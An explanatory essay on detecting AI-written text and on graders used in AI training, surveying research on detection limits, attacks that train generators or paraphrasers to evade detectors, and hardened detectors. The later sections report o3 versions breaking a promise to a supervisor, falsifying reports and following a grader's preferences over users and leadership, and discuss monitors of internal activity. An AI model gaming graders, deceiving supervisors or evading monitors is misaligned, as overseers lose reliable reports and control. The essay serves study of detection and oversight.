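Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit that applies to every possible detector:

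AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV² ÷ 2

TV is the total variation distance between AI and human text. It is the largest difference, across all sets of possible texts, between how often AI text and human text fall into the set. It is 0 if the two kinds of text are identically distributed and 1 if they never overlap.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) explain the limit in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*. At any threshold, the texts that a detector flags form one such set, so its catch rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV. On the graph, this ceiling rises in a straight line from TV to 1 as the false-positive rate goes from 0 to 1 − TV. The area under that part is (1 − TV²) ÷ 2. For the remaining width of TV, the ceiling stays at 1 and adds an area of TV, which brings the total to the limit.

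If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is 0.1, a detector's AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would catch no more than 11% of AI texts. If AI wrote 100 of 1,000 student essays, that detector would correctly flag at most 11 and wrongly flag about 9.

The limit is proven, but whether it matters in practice depends on how small TV is. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that TV shrinks as language models improve, and acknowledge that it is extremely hard to measure for real text. They tested the assumption on artificial sequences of three tokens and on four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. For GPT-2, they sorted the whole vocabulary into five groups and compared only the sequences of groups. Larger models came closer to human text by this measure, but the grouping discards most of the information a detector could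 use, so the true TV may be much larger.

More capable models may not write more like people. A base model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text, and developers then use instruction tuning to turn it into an assistant. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, had both versions of Llama-3-8B continue human-written passages from their opening sentences. The commercial detectors GPTZero and Pangram rated the base model's text as 97% and 99% likely to be human, but the instruction-tuned model's as only 30% and 17%. The detectors seem to recognise traces of instruction tuning more than machine writing in general. This supports the idea that closer imitations are harder to detect, but it also means that the assistants most people use imitate human writing less closely than their base models do.

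### Judging many texts together

Chakraborty and colleagues object that a defender often has more than one text to judge. If an account's posts are independent and all come from the same source, the distance between collections of AI posts and collections of human posts approaches 1 as the collections grow, unless the two kinds of post are exactly alike. In their analysis, the number of posts needed for detection grows as 1 ÷ TV², where TV is the distance between single AI and human posts, so a generator that halves TV makes the defender collect four times as many posts.

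A test that flags 55% of AI posts and 45% of human posts is almost useless on a single post. But if a defender applies it to 100 posts from an AI account and 100 from a human one, the AI account will have more flagged posts about 91% of the time. With 400 posts from each, this rises above 99%.

Large mail providers gained a similar advantage over bulk spam by comparing copies of a campaign across many mailboxes. A teacher with one essay or an accountant with one fraudulent email can't make this comparison. The defender also has to know which texts come from the same source. An attacker can hide this by posting from hundreds of accounts, much as bot operators spread their requests over millions of home internet connections.

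### Training a language model to evade detectors

A text generator cannot learn from a detector quite as a GAN does, because choosing a word is an all-or-nothing step that blocks the gradient. Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against* that the detector's scores alone were enough to train a generator against it. They had a small open model, Llama-2-7B, write two continuations of each prompt, then trained it to prefer the one the detector rated as more human, using up to 30,000 pairs.

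Training a language model to evade OpenAI's RoBERTa-large detector lowered the detector's AUROC from 0.84 to 0.63 within a day. The model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary web text. Allowing a larger loss of quality lowered the AUROC to 0.30, which means the detector usually rated the model's text as more human than text written by people.

The training also helped against some detectors that it had not used.

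| Detector | AUROC before | AUROC after training against RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| RoBERTa-base, a smaller version | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Originality, a commercial detector | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| DetectGPT | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| GPTZero | 0.57 | 0.63 |

Originality used a model similar to RoBERTa. DetectGPT instead rewords a text slightly and measures how much less probable the new version is according to a language model. The training had no effect on DetectGPT, so a defender could benefit from keeping a different type of detector in reserve.

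Training a model to evade a detector did not always make its text more like human writing. When Nicks and colleagues trained a model against GPTZero and let it move further from its original behaviour, its text evaded the detector even more often but made no sense.

Hu, Chen and Ho (2023), in *RADAR*, had earlier trained a paraphraser and a detector against each other. The paraphraser rewrote AI text so that the detector would be less likely to flag it, and the detector learned from human text, the original AI text and the rewritten versions. As in a GAN, the two took turns training, but the researchers mainly wanted a better detector. When GPT-3.5 rewrote the AI text, RADAR had an average AUROC of 0.857, compared with 0.651 for the next best detector. On unaltered text, RADAR scored 0.856 and the best rival 0.904, so hardening the detector made it slightly worse on unaltered input, as it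 did with PDF malware.

GPT-3.5 had not been trained to evade RADAR, though, so the test shows only that the detector coped with an unfamiliar paraphraser.

### AI-text detectors in 2025 and 2026

The best detectors now work very well on text that nobody has tried to disguise. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that Pangram 4 caught 97.3% of fully AI-written documents across a large set of benchmarks, with a false-positive rate of 0.3%. EditLens-3B, the strongest openly available detector before the study, caught 81.8%, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%.

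Ordinary paraphrasing is often a weak attack on detectors. In tests for *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a small language model rewrote ChatGPT's answers in two rounds, and on one of the two collections no detector's AUROC fell below 0.857. The rewriting model can add recognisable patterns. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) cites evidence that plain paraphrasing can make text easier to flag, whereas paraphrasing guided by a detector evades even robust detectors.

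Attacks that adapt to detectors are much more effective. *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (2025) used a training method like that of Nicks and colleagues to shift the style of two models, which reduced detectors' average performance by 5 to 35 percentage points. In *StealthRL*, Ranganath and Ramesh (2026) trained a paraphraser against several open detectors at once while rewarding it for preserving the meaning. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detectors then caught an average of 2.4% of the AI text, compared with 1% for random guessing. The attack also worked on detectors not used in the training.

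Commercial detectors are vulnerable too. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested Undetectable AI, a commercial "humanizer" that rewrites text to make it look human. On texts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram's average AI score after rewriting was 0.03 to 0.04. Pangram and GPTZero also agreed less about which texts looked most like AI, with the correlation between them falling from 0.74 to 0.19. The rewritten texts were longer and used a smaller range of words. Their low scores may be consistent with Pangram 4's good benchmark results, because a humanizer's makers can keep testing against current detectors, while the texts in a benchmark stay the same.

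An attacker may not need to query a detector. Xu, Zhong and colleagues lightly trained base models on 11,757 pairs of passages to turn AI paraphrases back into the human originals. Running a text through such a model repeatedly made GPTZero and Pangram rate it as more human, although its meaning drifted further with each round.

Some features survive this kind of adaptation better than others. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025), in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, built a detector on a neural network that recognises individual authors' styles. They gave it 100 examples of a model's normal writing, then trained the model to evade detectors, as Nicks and colleagues had. Training against Fast-DetectGPT, a standard detector, lowered that detector's AUROC from 0.65 to 0.35. The style detector's AUROC fell only from 0.97 to 0.96, even when the model was trained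 to evade it.

Rivera Soto and colleagues think this is because there is no single human style to aim for. When they trained a paraphraser to imitate a particular author from 16 samples, its output evaded every detector they tested, including the style detector, if the detectors classified one document at a time. The AI text became recognisable again as they gave the detectors more documents to classify together, which Chakraborty and colleagues had predicted.

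Rajendhran and colleagues looked for evidence of authorship that survives rewording. Their detector reads only an outline of a document's claims or events and how they are organised. It caught 91.1% of fully AI-written documents at a false-positive rate of 0.6%. Changing a document's ideas takes more work than changing its words, so this evidence may be harder to fake. But nobody in the study trained a generator to evade the detector, which an attacker could do.

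In the same study, Pangram 4 flagged 92.4% of the documents that a language model wrote from detailed human outlines, while the outline detector flagged 6.8%. The correct label for these documents depends on whether a publisher or teacher objects to AI wording or to AI ideas.

### Graders used in training

Developers also use automatic graders to train AI models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The grader may be another neural network or a fixed set of tests. Like a spam filter, it separates wanted items from unwanted ones, but developers use its score for every attempt to train the model.

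A model that tries to do what its developer intended and one that tries to satisfy the grader will usually behave alike, because the grader mostly rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents about OpenAI. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing tasks at all costs and the company's leadership demanded honesty, while in the other these preferences were reversed.

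Each copy then received a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. Breaking the promise let it complete the task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise in about 300 attempts.

| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

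The late version had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. Most of the difference therefore came from the other copy, which became far more honest after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

The researchers also tested harmless preferences, such as whether code should use single or double quotation marks. Over four stages of training, the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over those of users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The results changed much less when the documents set two of the others against each other. Højmark and colleagues checked whether later versions had learned the documents' contents better, but this did not adequately explain the trend.

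A spammer's list of innocent words works until the filter changes, and then the spammer needs new ones. The late version of o3 seems to have learned something more general, because new information about the grader was enough to change its behaviour. If a developer replaces a flawed grader, the model may therefore adapt as soon as it learns what the new one rewards.

The evidence comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. It shows that the model's attention to the grader grew during training, but it does not show that the model could deceive a capable detector.

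### Which of the older conditions still hold

The contest is different for a website that checks for AI text than for a developer that grades its own model. The table compares the two cases on the conditions that mattered most for spam filters, malware scanners and CAPTCHAs.

| Condition | Detecting other people's AI text | Grading a developer's own model |
|---|---|---|
| Last move | Goes to whoever adapts faster, and a single text leaves no time to respond | The developer can stop training and then examine the model |
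| Feedback to the generator | Unlimited from open detectors, limited from commercial ones | A score for every graded attempt |
| Correct labels | Reliable for text from before 2022, often uncertain since | Good where tests can check the answer, poor elsewhere |
| Evidence that is hard to fake | An account's history, and perhaps style or ideas | The model's internal activity |
| False positives | Accusations against honest writers | Good work discarded, or time spent on investigation |
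| One miss | Usually minor, but serious in targeted fraud | Training may reinforce it, and it could be serious after release |

The developer's strongest advantage is that it controls both the generator and the detector. No mail provider could stop spammers from adapting while it built a better filter, but a developer can freeze a model, collect as much of its output as it likes and test it with detectors kept out of its training. The results for DetectGPT suggest that this works best when the reserved detector is a different kind from those used in training. If the developer keeps retraining the model until it passes the reserved detector, that detector becomes part of the training too.

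A developer can also examine a model's internal activity, which a mail provider could never do with a spammer. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of this kind found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, though neither the task nor the model had mentioned grading. Internal activity resembles a sender's reputation because the generator cannot change either just by rewording its output. This advantage might disappear if training rewarded the model for a low score on the monitor.

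Limiting queries is the weakest of the three advantages. For commercial detectors, Nicks and colleagues trained on no more than 10,000 pairs of texts, which required 20,000 scores. A company could refuse to give one customer that many. But attackers can train against open detectors, and the base-model paraphraser needed no scores. A developer can restrict a model's access to a detector after release, but must provide the grader's scores during training because the model learns from them.

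Those scores provide feedback on a scale that few spammers could match. If a model makes 10 million attempts during training and fools the grader once in every 100,000, it will fool the grader about 100 times. Each success makes the model more likely to repeat the trick, so a trick that was rare at first can become common. An email provider would see a similar trick spread through spam and retrain its filter, helped by users' reports. But a grader that is fooled records bad work as good, and the developer won't find out unless someone checks.

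The biggest difference from the older contests may be the consequences of one miss. A filter that misses one spam message in 1,000 has nearly done its job. One undetected act by an AI system could cause a disaster, and a detector that catches 99.9% of attempts would miss at least one of 1,000 independent attempts about 63% of the time. However, a developer who catches a model once can withdraw it, whereas a spammer loses little when a filter blocks a message. An AI system that must go undetected through ten independent steps, each with a 50% chance of exposure, would succeed less than once in 1,000 tries.

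### Reasons for confidence and for doubt

Few of these researchers argue directly from spam or malware, but their disagreement follows similar lines. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that detection will almost always be possible with enough samples, because AI and human text are very unlikely to become exactly alike. Rivera Soto and colleagues support this with an attack that beat every detector tested on single documents but became detectable over many. Bulk spammers lost to large providers partly because they had to send so much, and people who use AI for propaganda or fake reviews also need volume. An AI developer is even better placed than a mail provider to detect them, because it can generate unlimited samples from its own model.

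Nicks and colleagues advise teachers and policymakers not to rely on current detectors, because a modest amount of training lets a generator evade them. Sadasivan and colleagues add that making a detector less likely to accuse innocent writers makes it miss more AI text. Schools and publishers are among the main users of detectors, and collecting more samples does not help a teacher who must judge one essay.

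Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking, their term for following the grader's preferences, to grow as developers use more reinforcement learning. If a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like a well-intentioned one whenever a grader is watching, no number of samples from those situations would reveal the difference. Chakraborty and colleagues' argument fails only in this case, where the outputs are identical. The developer therefore has to create situations in which the two models would act differently. The invented documents did this for o3, but Højmark and colleagues are unsure that the method will work on future models, which might detect that someone had altered their beliefs.
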